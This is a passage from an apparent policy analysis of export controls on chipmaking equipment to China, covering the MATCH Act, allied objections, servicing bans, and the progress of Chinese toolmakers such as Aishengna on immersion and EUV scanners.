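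On the other hand, one diverted machine does far more damage than one diverted chip. An immersion scanner running at half its rated speed, with 80 exposures per wafer, can print about 15,000 wafers a year. That is enough for about 380,000 Ascend 950s at the yields assumed earlier for SMIC, provided the fab has all the other tools it needs. Smugglers would have to bring in about 190,000 H100s every year to supply the same computing power.

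Immersion scanners can also be diverted without being smuggled. A Chinese company can buy one openly to make 28 nm chips and then use it to make 7 nm chips. The machine's size makes it easy to track to the factory but doesn't help anyone monitor how it is used there. This problem does not arise with EUV scanners, because the Dutch government has licensed no sales of them to China.

The physical advantage of tools over chips shrinks quickly as the items get smaller. The equipment in Applied's illegal shipments cost about $2.2 million per implanter, a small fraction of the price of a scanner, and travelled in several boxes. A chuck is smaller still, and files don't need to be physically shipped. Even at the implanter's scale, though, tools are easier to trace than chips because few companies make them and those companies keep records. BIS reconstructed the Applied shipments from the company's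 own emails and documents, which would be hard to do with a chain of small chip resellers.

### Closing the gaps, and the price

McGuire and the House committee both want to ban sales to China of any tool that can handle 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. The ban would apply regardless of who the buyer was or what it promised, and toolmakers could hardly design around it, since a machine that can't take these wafers is useless to an advanced fab. But most fabs at 90 nm and below use the same wafers, so the ban would also hold back China's production of ordinary chips. Although McGuire counts this as a benefit, it makes it much harder to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to support the proposal.

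The February letter proposes that allies restrict every component that China cannot make itself. If the allies missed a deadline, Washington could ban American components from the most important tools bound for China. The House committee wants BIS to ask toolmakers each year to identify critical components, which suggests that the government does not have a good list.

FDD (2026) describes an April 2026 bill that would stop American firms from servicing advanced tools in China. McGuire thinks BIS could already restrict servicing by foreign engineers. An existing rule lets BIS require a licence from anyone who services illegally exported equipment. To apply it, BIS would declare that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some of their tools through illegal exports. It now has 54 admitted examples of this for SMIC.

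A servicing ban conflicts with another of the committee's proposals, which would require toolmakers to inspect their customers' fabs regularly and track where the machines are. The toolmakers' engineers are the foreigners best placed to notice that a 28 nm line has started making something else, and a ban would remove them from the fabs. The committee would allow some exceptions, such as servicing a lithography machine to protect the controlled technology inside it.

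All this would cost the toolmakers a lot of money, since China spent $38 billion with the five of them in 2024. Ball, who favours tighter controls, warns that the United States already bears the cost of its rules for little benefit, because foreign competitors take the business. Sales figures support this, as the American companies' sales to restricted Chinese buyers fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled.

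The committee answers that the demand would move elsewhere. It quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that if China were shut out, the fabs "would be built somewhere else", perhaps after a temporary disruption. This is plausible for fabs making chips that the world would buy anyway, but less plausible for fabs that exist because Beijing wants to be self-sufficient, since no other country has a reason to build those.

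The other objection is that a ban would push China to replace the tools, as CSET found earlier controls had done. The committee replies that China set out to replace them long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV by 2030, and China's toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use. But they also need customers. A fab manager who can buy an etcher from Lam has little reason to risk the fab's yield on an untested Chinese one, and a countrywide ban would remove the option of buying from Lam.

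The committee's better argument is that narrow controls let Chinese toolmakers replace one kind of machine at a time and test it in a fab full of working foreign equipment. A broad ban would force them to replace everything at once, with fewer new fabs to learn in, though they could still practise in existing fabs for as long as the foreign machines there kept running. The effect of a ban probably differs from tool to tool. A ban on etching tools would give domestic customers to Chinese companies, which already have a foothold in that market, while a ban on lithography tools would leave Chinese fabs with very little else to buy.

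## The MATCH Act: pressing allies to match US rules

A countrywide ban on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China would achieve little if only American companies had to obey it. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers a few months to adopt such a ban. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The hedge argument assumes that companies in supplier countries will withhold the tools, and the bill is meant to make them do so even if their governments do not agree.

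### Which machines and factories

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (S. 4281, 2026) has one set of rules for the most important machines and a broader set for certain factories.

A machine or component comes under the first set if China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot replace it. A Chinese equivalent counts as a replacement only if China makes enough to meet 75% of those countries' demand and leading chipmakers elsewhere would use it as readily as the market leader's model. The bill makes this comparison as of the day it becomes law. The bill also explicitly includes all immersion DUV scanners, etch and deposition tools for through-silicon vias (the vertical connections in HBM), cryogenic etchers, and cobalt deposition tools.

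Many earlier US rules described tools by technical thresholds, such as how deep a hole an etcher can cut. A test of whether China can replace the tool suits the hedge argument better, because officials could add a bonding machine, or a tool for some future kind of accelerator, without predicting which chips will matter. They would still have to notice the tool in their yearly review, and the tool would need some link to American technology.

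Officials would refuse licences to sell or service these machines anywhere in China, except for existing factories owned by companies from outside the four countries, such as Samsung and SK Hynix.

The broader rules would apply to any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, and to every site of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and China's toolmakers. These facilities could not buy anything that contains American parts or depends on American technology, which includes practically all chipmaking equipment. SMIC could no longer buy a scanner for a 28 nm fab and use it in a 7 nm one, because the rules would cover both.

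### What happens if an ally refuses

The Senate bill sets out a sequence:

1. The Commerce and State Departments start negotiating with allies at once, and within 60 days they list the tools and factories.
2. By day 150, Commerce restricts American-made tools, and the two departments certify whether each ally's controls have "the same practical effect". They can extend the deadline for certification once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps.
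3. If an ally has not matched the controls, Commerce claims authority over its tools and refuses licences to sell or service them.
4. Commerce may lift these controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones, and has to reimpose them if the ally later weakens its own.

Commerce could carry out the third step directly by ending the Netherlands' and Japan's exemption from the foreign direct product rule. It could also set conditions on component exports, for example by letting Cymer's light sources leave California only if the finished ASML scanner does not go to China.

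An ally that wanted to comply might still miss the deadline. The Dutch government took nearly six months to bring its much narrower 2023 rule into force. It would also need EU sanctions to stop unlisted equipment from going to a particular company. It could come close to complying by refusing licences for scanners and spare parts, but US officials would have to decide whether that was enough.

### The Senate and House versions

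The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. An unsigned briefing, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, gives the vote as 36–8. The text offered to the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is milder than the Senate bill in most respects.

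| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for tools | refusal | presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | refusal | licence required, standard less clear |
| Immersion scanners | names all of them | refers to existing control categories |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | names both | names neither, but covers their advanced fabs |
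| If allies do not follow | US toolmakers face the controls anyway | no duty to impose controls that allies don't match |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

The expiry date is the most important difference for the hedge argument. Unless Congress renewed it, a law passed in December 2026 would lapse at the end of 2031, too early to affect who can make the AI hardware of the late 2030s.

Chinese companies would use the time before the deadline to buy chipmaking tools. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, they would receive about 37 in 150 days and 74 in 300. Under both versions of the bill, officials who want to extend the deadline must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

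On 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not yet law, but its supporters were trying to include it in the final version of the defence authorisation act for 2027. The House had passed its version of that act on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), Congress is expected to vote in mid-December, and the bill has almost no chance of failing while it is attached to the defence act. On 5 December, 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, still described a 150-day deadline, which suggests that negotiators are starting from the Senate text, though they may change it.

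Stanciuc reports that support in Washington grew after an alleged spying case connected to Nvidia, which makes chips rather than tools. The White House has kept some distance from the bill. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had described it as Congress's initiative. This matters because the executive branch would certify whether allied rules are equivalent, and an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could accept fairly weak ones.

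### Scanners without ASML's engineers

The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, remote troubleshooting, training and advice on adjusting a process. A servicing ban would therefore affect scanners that Chinese companies have bought but not installed, and it would end help with raising yield as well as repairs.

More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers spent over $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate for 2024 implies a price of $55–80 million per immersion scanner. At that price, $13 billion would buy 160 to 240 of them, so immersion scanners probably make up much of the total number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs.

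IO+ estimates that ASML would lose $1–1.5 billion in service revenue. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to $3.3–5 million for each of 300 machines, or 4–9% of the price of a new immersion scanner. Some of the money presumably pays for upgrades, but Chinese fabs probably wouldn't spend so much if their own staff could do all the work.

It is much less certain how often the machines need ASML's own engineers, or how fast output would fall without them. McGuire doubts that China could keep the scanners running. Critics of the bill think Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines. A lot depends on how many spare parts the fabs have stored and how much routine maintenance their technicians already do, and outsiders know little about either. The table below starts with 300 working machines and applies three rates of loss, chosen as illustrations rather than forecasts.

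| Machines lost each year | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 219 | 177 |
| 25% | 225 | 127 | 71 |
| 50% | 150 | 38 | 9 |

Under the assumptions used earlier for SMIC, two to eleven immersion scanners could print all the AI dies Huawei wants in 2026. Even if half the remaining machines failed each year, China would have enough to meet that demand for about five to seven years if it put AI chips ahead of everything else. The fabs could also strip broken scanners for parts, which would slow the decline.

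Counting working machines may understate the damage to advanced chip production, though. A scanner that has drifted out of calibration might still print 28 nm chips but be unable to align the repeated exposures that 7 nm chips need, so output of AI chips could fall long before the machines stopped. The ban would also cover foreign engineers who maintain etching, deposition and inspection tools. A shortage of those tools probably limits SMIC's advanced lines more than a shortage of scanners does.

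### The sponsors and their critics

The sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools that they cannot build themselves, according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026). They also complain that foreign toolmakers can sell where American ones cannot. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argues that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway, because Beijing will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually pushes the company out.

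European governments object mainly to Washington deciding for them. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. He argued that Europe and the United States need each other and that existing agreements already deal with the security concerns. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Two days later, Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

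Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake, since Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf supply ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

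Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls are effective and there is no leakage. If leakage means illegal exports, little public evidence contradicts him. But the sponsors mostly object to legal exports, such as ASML's sales to Chinese companies that are under American restrictions. The two sides disagree about which Chinese factories should be able to buy tools, so better enforcement of the current rules would not settle the dispute.

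Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon, Canon and ASML among the bill's primary targets, and 葉 adds Tokyo Electron. Japanese law has no general way to block sales to a named chipmaker, so Japan's government would probably need to pass new legislation or use its existing licences very strictly. A common rule would at least protect Japanese companies from losing Chinese orders to Dutch or American competitors.

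China rejects the bill as an attempt to extend American law to other countries. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) makes this case and cites regulations of 7 April that allow countermeasures against such foreign laws. IO+ reports that Chinese decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then face punishment in China for cancelling a service contract and in the United States for honouring it.

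### What toolmakers could lose

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from nearly a third in 2025. If total sales continue at the pace of its record third quarter, that 20% would be about €9.4 billion a year. The "up to $9 billion" that IO+ considers at risk is therefore close to all of ASML's sales in China.

JPMorgan forecasts a smaller loss, with the controls reducing ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. If China would otherwise have accounted for a fifth of sales, the forecast implies that ASML would keep or replace about half of that business. That is plausible, since foreign-owned fabs in China could continue buying and customers elsewhere want more machines.

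The American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had about $19 billion of Chinese revenue at risk in 2025, by the unsigned briefing's estimate. The three sold a little over $20 billion of tools in China in 2024, so this estimate also seems to assume they would lose nearly all their sales there. The bill would end fewer sales than that, because Chinese companies outside the named groups could still buy tools for older chips if China made good equivalents.

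Opponents argue that lost sales would leave less money for research, and so weaken the technical lead that makes controls possible. This argument is not very convincing for ASML at present. If its third-quarter sales had been 10% lower and its costs unchanged, its profit would have been about €3.8 billion instead of €5 billion. The argument is stronger for Japanese toolmakers, which sold about half their equipment to China in early 2024, and it would be stronger for all toolmakers if demand for AI chips slumped.

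### Whether pressure on allies works

The sponsors have good evidence that narrow rules leave gaps. China bought most of its immersion scanners while the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all had controls. American toolmakers sold less to restricted Chinese companies, while ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more. EUV scanners, the only machines the Dutch withhold from the whole country, are also the only ones China has never received.

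The EUV case also supports the critics, because the Dutch government made that decision itself, under heavy American pressure but without the US claiming legal authority over the sale. Part of the critics' argument also appears in the Senate bill, which calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

Waiting for allies to act has achieved less since then. After Washington exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its broadest rule in December 2024, the Dutch added some inspection tools to their control list, but neither country adopted a general limit on servicing. Unilateral action had worked somewhat better a year earlier, when the Dutch government responded to an American rule on two mid-range ASML scanners by requiring its own export licenses for both. That rule cost ASML very little, but the MATCH Act would cost it far more, and the Dutch government has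 discussed countermeasures with the act in mind.

US policy on chip exports makes the pressure on allies harder to justify. Critics in Europe point out that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, while telling ASML to give up sales for security reasons.

The claim that coercion would damage cooperation is untested at this scale. In the short run, ASML would probably comply, since it can't build scanners without American components. Over time, the bill would give foreign toolmakers a reason to stop buying those components, because any American content would bring a machine under US rules. The US could still claim jurisdiction over machines without them, since the machines would contain chips made with American tools, but it would have no parts left to withhold. Replacing something as complex as Cymer's light source would take ASML years,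 so the risk is small if the goal is to delay China until 2030, but serious if the controls are meant to last for decades.

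## China's toolmakers and the domestic immersion machine of 2026

Controls on a chipmaking tool stop working once Chinese companies can make an equivalent in large enough numbers. The hedge argument assumes that this will take longer than the advantage from the controls has to last. By 2026, Chinese companies had replaced a good part of the foreign equipment for etching and deposition, but almost none for lithography. In July of that year, news came out that a state-backed company in Shanghai was producing immersion scanners. A month earlier, a detailed forecast had put large-scale use of Chinese immersion scanners for 7 nm chips in the mid-2030s.

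### Progress by type of tool

The best data on market shares come from CSET. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) updates them to cover 2025. The table shows these figures alongside market research firm Yole Group's assessment of how fast Chinese fabs are replacing foreign tools.

| Step | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Replacement in Chinese fabs |
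|---|---|---|
| Polishing (CMP) | 12.6% | rapid |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | rapid for etching, steady for wet cleaning |
| Deposition | 9.8% | rapid |
| Ion implantation | up 2.8 points in a year | steady, but foreign suppliers dominate |
| Inspection and measurement | – | steady, but foreign suppliers dominate the high end |
| Lithography | 0.2% | foreign suppliers dominate |

Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their share of the Chinese market is much higher than their share of world sales. If China buys a third of the world's etching and cleaning tools, for example, 10.2% of world sales could be as much as 31% of Chinese purchases.

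Chinese companies' share of the world market for deposition tools rose from 7.4% to 9.8% in 2025. If it kept rising by the same number of points each year, it would take almost ten years to reach a third of the market, which is roughly China's whole demand. If it grew by a third each year, it would take four to five years. Progress in advanced fabs will probably be slower than either projection, because Chinese companies started with the easier machines.

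By contrast, Chinese companies lost share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging equipment in 2025, though CSET had found Chinese gains in test tools and advanced packaging tools between 2019 and 2024. However, Yole Group counts the machines that thin wafers, a step in making HBM, among those that Chinese fabs are replacing quickly.

### Two figures for the same year

In 2025 Chinese tools made up about 35% of the tools installed in Chinese fabs but only about 23% of the money the fabs spent on new tools. Both figures come from the Chinese research firm JW Insights, by way of 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. They differ mainly because one counts machines and the other counts money. If both described the same purchases, the average Chinese tool would cost 55% as much as the average foreign one:

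(0.23 / 0.35) / (0.77 / 0.65) = 0.55

Chinese toolmakers charge less, but they also sell cheaper kinds of tool. Chinese fabs still import nearly all their scanners, and an immersion scanner can cost almost $90 million.

It is less clear which machines the 35% covers. 이 describes it as a share of all the equipment in the fabs, up from 25% a year earlier. A share of the whole stock could hardly rise that fast. Even if 60% of new tools were Chinese, the fabs would have had to expand their total stock by 40% in one year. The figure makes more sense as a share of the tools that fabs installed during 2025, and *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) can be read that way.

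The share by value is the better guide to how much business foreign companies have lost. Yole Group estimates that China's market for chipmaking tools was worth $46.7 billion in 2025, so a 23% Chinese share would be about $10.7 billion. For 2023, CSIS put the Chinese share at 9.6%, and the research firm Bernstein put it at 15%. The estimates use different methods, but together they suggest that the share rose by 8 to 13 percentage points in two years.

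Neither figure measures independence from foreign suppliers, because a tool counts as Chinese even if its most difficult parts are Japanese.

### The companies, the state and the customers

Naura, a state-backed maker of etching and deposition tools, is China's largest toolmaker. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) cites a ranking by 2025 sales that places Naura fifth in the world, up from eighth in 2022. Naura ranks above KLA, whose total revenue is much larger, so the ranking probably leaves out some of KLA's business. AMEC, which specialises in plasma etching, came thirteenth. More than 8,800 of its process chambers, the sealed units where etching or deposition takes place, were on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

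Piotech, a younger company, makes deposition tools, including tools for atomic layer deposition. Its 2025 revenue was about 13 times its 2020 revenue, Tom's Hardware reports. The leading Chinese toolmakers grew by an average of 30.5% in 2025 and the leading foreign ones by 9.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026).

Profits have not kept up with sales. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, sees margins shrinking at the leading Chinese toolmakers because they are undercutting each other to win orders that used to go to foreign companies. Lower prices help the fabs but leave the toolmakers with less of their own money for research.

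The state can make up the difference for some time. The third phase of China's national chip fund aims to invest $48 billion, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* finds that the fund has made chipmaking tools a priority. Earlier support was also large, with Naura alone receiving $1.3 billion from the state in 2021.

Officials have also tried to get fabs to buy Chinese tools. The government's 2015 roadmap included targets for Chinese suppliers to provide half the equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm by 2025. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, although the government had published no such rule.

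Before 2022 the memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers, and it now plans fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). TrendForce also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on fab equipment in China will grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. Even if Chinese toolmakers kept only a 23% share, they would sell about $14 billion of equipment in 2028.

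### Twenty years of trying to build a scanner

China's toolmakers have done much worse in lithography than in etching or deposition. China set up Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) in 2002 to build DUV scanners. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and a publication called The Substrate, covers the company's history. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a scanner that used 248 nm light, then dropped it because few customers were interested. In 2011 it built a prototype that used 193 nm light, but this was a dry scanner rather than an immersion one, and SMEE never sold it commercially. SMEE found buyers for machines used in packaging, and in 2025 it moved that business to a separate company.

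Chinese fabs had little reason to help SMEE improve its scanners while they could buy better ones from ASML. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a domestic machine in its fab. Without fabs running its scanners, SMEE could not find out how the machines performed over thousands of wafers.

Huawei's loss of access to TSMC in 2020 led a new group of companies to enter the field. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that grew out of Huawei, was founded in 2021, and its lithography affiliate Yuliangsheng apparently in 2022. By September 2025, SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng.

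### The Shanghai machine

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion scanners. Two days later, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. It has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and company records show that it shares Yuliangsheng's address. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to receive the first machines in 2026.

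| | Immersion scanners |
|---|---|
| Aishengna's plan for 2026 | about 5 |
| Aishengna's plan for 2027 | about 20 |
| China's purchases from ASML in 2024 | about 90 |
| ASML's expected shipments to all customers in 2026 | about 130 |
| ASML machines running in China | about 350 |

The last figure is an estimate cited by the commentator @lithos_graphein in *Lithography War* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) gives the figure for ASML's shipments and reports that ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027. That increase, about 39 machines, is almost twice what Aishengna hopes to make that year.

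Outsiders know little about how well the machine works. It prints the features of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure, and its designers reportedly modelled it on ASML's NXT:1950i, a machine from the late 2000s. But All About Industries found no reliable figures for its throughput, long-term stability or overlay (how accurately it lines up each pattern with the one below). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) also notes that nobody had disclosed throughput or overlay. Overlay matters most for AI chips, which need multi-patterning.

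Accounts of its use in factories differ slightly. The Reuters story of 29 July said only that deliveries would take place in 2026, and its source thought the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that fabs were testing them. Both accounts place the machine in testing rather than regular production, and testing on a live line can take months.

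The machine also contains critical parts from Japan, and ChinaTechNews reports that supplier delays held back output in 2026. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) identifies the light source and the precision optics as the likely weak points, and reports that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography. Japan could therefore withhold photoresist or parts to slow even a Chinese fab that had only Chinese scanners.

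### What a few 28 nm scanners could change

Twenty-five machines by the end of 2027 would equal about 7% of the number of ASML machines already running in China. They could have a disproportionate effect on AI, because two to eleven ASML scanners would be enough to print all the AI dies Huawei wants in 2026. If Aishengna's machines were half as productive as ASML's, 25 of them could take over the 28 nm work of about twelve ASML scanners. A fab could then move those scanners to 7 nm chips, so the domestic machines would increase the capacity for AI chips even if they printed none themselves.

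This would matter little for now, because scanners are not the bottleneck in Huawei's output. It would matter more if the MATCH Act ended ASML's servicing of China's scanners. If China then lost 30 scanners in the first year, the lowest rate considered earlier, 20 half-productive machines would make up for a third of the lost capacity.

Chinese fabs are behaving as though they will still need ASML for some time. *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reported in October that ASML's sales in China rose by 109% in a single quarter. Fabs may be stocking up before the American bill passes, but they would have less reason to if they trusted the domestic machine to arrive in time.

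### Whether July refuted the forecast

The AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese immersion machines capable of making 7 nm chips would enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. It estimated this date by taking a Chinese starting point and adding the time that ASML or the whole industry had needed. ChinaTechNews presented the July news as an embarrassment for the project, but the forecast was for a more demanding milestone than the one reported in July.

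| Chinese starting point | Comparable stage abroad | Years from there to the milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE's founding, 2002 | first DUV research tool, 1988 | 30, to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018 | 2032 |
| SMEE's first 248 nm scanner, 2011 | ASML's first, 1991 | 27, to the same point | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML in 2007 | 8, to a scanner capable of 7 nm in 2015 | 2033 |
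| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML in 2007 | 11, to TSMC's 7 nm production | 2036 |

Five machines under test, with no evidence yet of 7 nm production, do not meet that definition. The forecast was also close to the July news. It predicted that Yuliangsheng would have a machine similar to the NXT:1950i in 2027, and Aishengna, which absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, apparently had one in 2026. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i in 2009, six years before its 7 nm-capable scanner and nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding those six to nine years to 2026 gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than the forecast's own range for that method.

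The method may still underestimate how quickly Aishengna can progress on immersion machines. ASML's timeline partly reflects when its customers wanted 7 nm chips, and in 2009 nobody was ready to make them. Aishengna's customers already know how to make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning and can tell the company exactly what they need. Its engineers can also take apart the ASML machines that China owns. But Aishengna can't draw on world-leading optics and laser suppliers, as ASML could.

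UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce. This is earlier than the AI Futures Project's range, even though UBS rates China's current abilities lower, comparing them to ASML's around 2004. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, since a company can produce many machines that are good enough for 28 nm but not 7 nm. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

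A group of Chinese academics and industry executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, has published a similar goal for the five-year plan that ends in 2030. They proposed that China should have stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line with only domestic equipment. A trial line by 2030 would be consistent with large-scale use in the early 2030s.

None of the historical comparisons includes help from AI. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up software development in particular, since an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and to reduce the number of physical experiments through better simulation. It considers the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty. Engineers would still have to polish mirrors and run test wafers, so AI progress seems more likely to change forecasts for the late 2030s than for the next two or three years.

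### The EUV prototype

China is also developing an EUV machine in a secret government programme that involves Huawei. In early 2025, the team finished a prototype that takes up nearly a whole factory floor. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It contains parts from old ASML machines and the second-hand market, and former ASML employees helped to build it. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them to learn how they work.

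The official target is to make working chips with the machine by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to James. Either date would mark the first working chip, not commercial production. ASML shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, but its customers did not use EUV for commercial chips until 2019. Based on ASML's timeline, the AI Futures Project estimates that China will reach large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044. UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

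Three parts of the machine show why the steps after the first light take so long.

- **The light source** has to be powerful as well as steady. A source with a tenth of the power needs ten times as long for each exposure, so a machine can work in a laboratory and still be useless in a fab. ASML first tried to make the light from xenon before turning to tin droplets. China can skip that detour, but it still has to hit 50,000 droplets a second for months on end.
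- **The mirrors** replace lenses because glass absorbs EUV light. Even a very good one, with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%, remains. Small errors in the mirrors' shape also blur the pattern, and Zeiss, which makes ASML's, sells them to nobody else.
- **The stages** carry the wafer and the photomask. An immersion machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour has 13 seconds for each one, and it prints a wafer in about 90 separate rectangles. It therefore has about 0.15 seconds to move to each rectangle and expose it, and the wafer has to stay within a few nanometres of its intended position. EUV machines run more slowly but need even better positioning, and they work in a vacuum.

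China may also have a complete EUV machine to study. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). If the suspicion is right, this would be the first EUV machine known to have reached China despite the ban. Chinese engineers could learn from it how the parts fit together, but not how Zeiss polishes the mirrors.

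Other Chinese teams are trying to avoid ASML's design. A group associated with Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and has reportedly received money for a test site. A Chinese machine called Xizhi draws patterns on the wafer with an electron beam and needs no photomask. Electron beams can draw very fine lines, but they draw a circuit piece by piece, which is far too slow for mass production.

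### Whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers

The most common objection to tool controls is that they speed up China's development of rival machines. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, repeated it in October 2026, when he told reporters that the MATCH Act would have this effect (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but other evidence supports the claim.

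In April 2018 the United States stopped sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point, according to CSIS, and told local governments to do everything they could to promote the chip industry. The next year YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from YMTC's supply chain. American Affairs (2026) argues that making chipmaking tools at home has since become Beijing's top priority in industrial policy. The export controls also brought Chinese toolmakers more customers.

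CSIS argued in its 2024 study that China's goals and subsidies came before the export controls. China called for self-sufficiency in chips in 2006, nine years before the roadmap, and the national chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015. In data CSIS collected, research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 onwards, but the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021, just as the controls became much stricter. One possible reason is that the rules of 2022 and 2023 cut off American parts and advice. Another is that fabs were spending heavily on foreign tools while they still could, which left less demand for Chinese ones. The data leave out Huawei's toolmakers, whose spending may have grown the most.

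AMEC's sales show a similar pattern. The company reports average growth of more than 35% a year since 2012, and its revenue grew just over fivefold between 2020 and 2025, or about 38% a year. If both figures are compound rates, AMEC grew by roughly 33% a year before 2020. Fast growth is usually harder to sustain as a company gets larger, so the controls may have helped more than the small difference between these rates indicates.

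CSIS's argument is weak on timing. Naura's $1.3 billion in state support came before the broad controls of October 2022 but after the United States had acted against ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and SMIC. YMTC began its campaign when no major American control applied to it, because it feared that one would. If companies respond to controls before they arrive, comparing the years before and after 2022 will miss much of the controls' effect.

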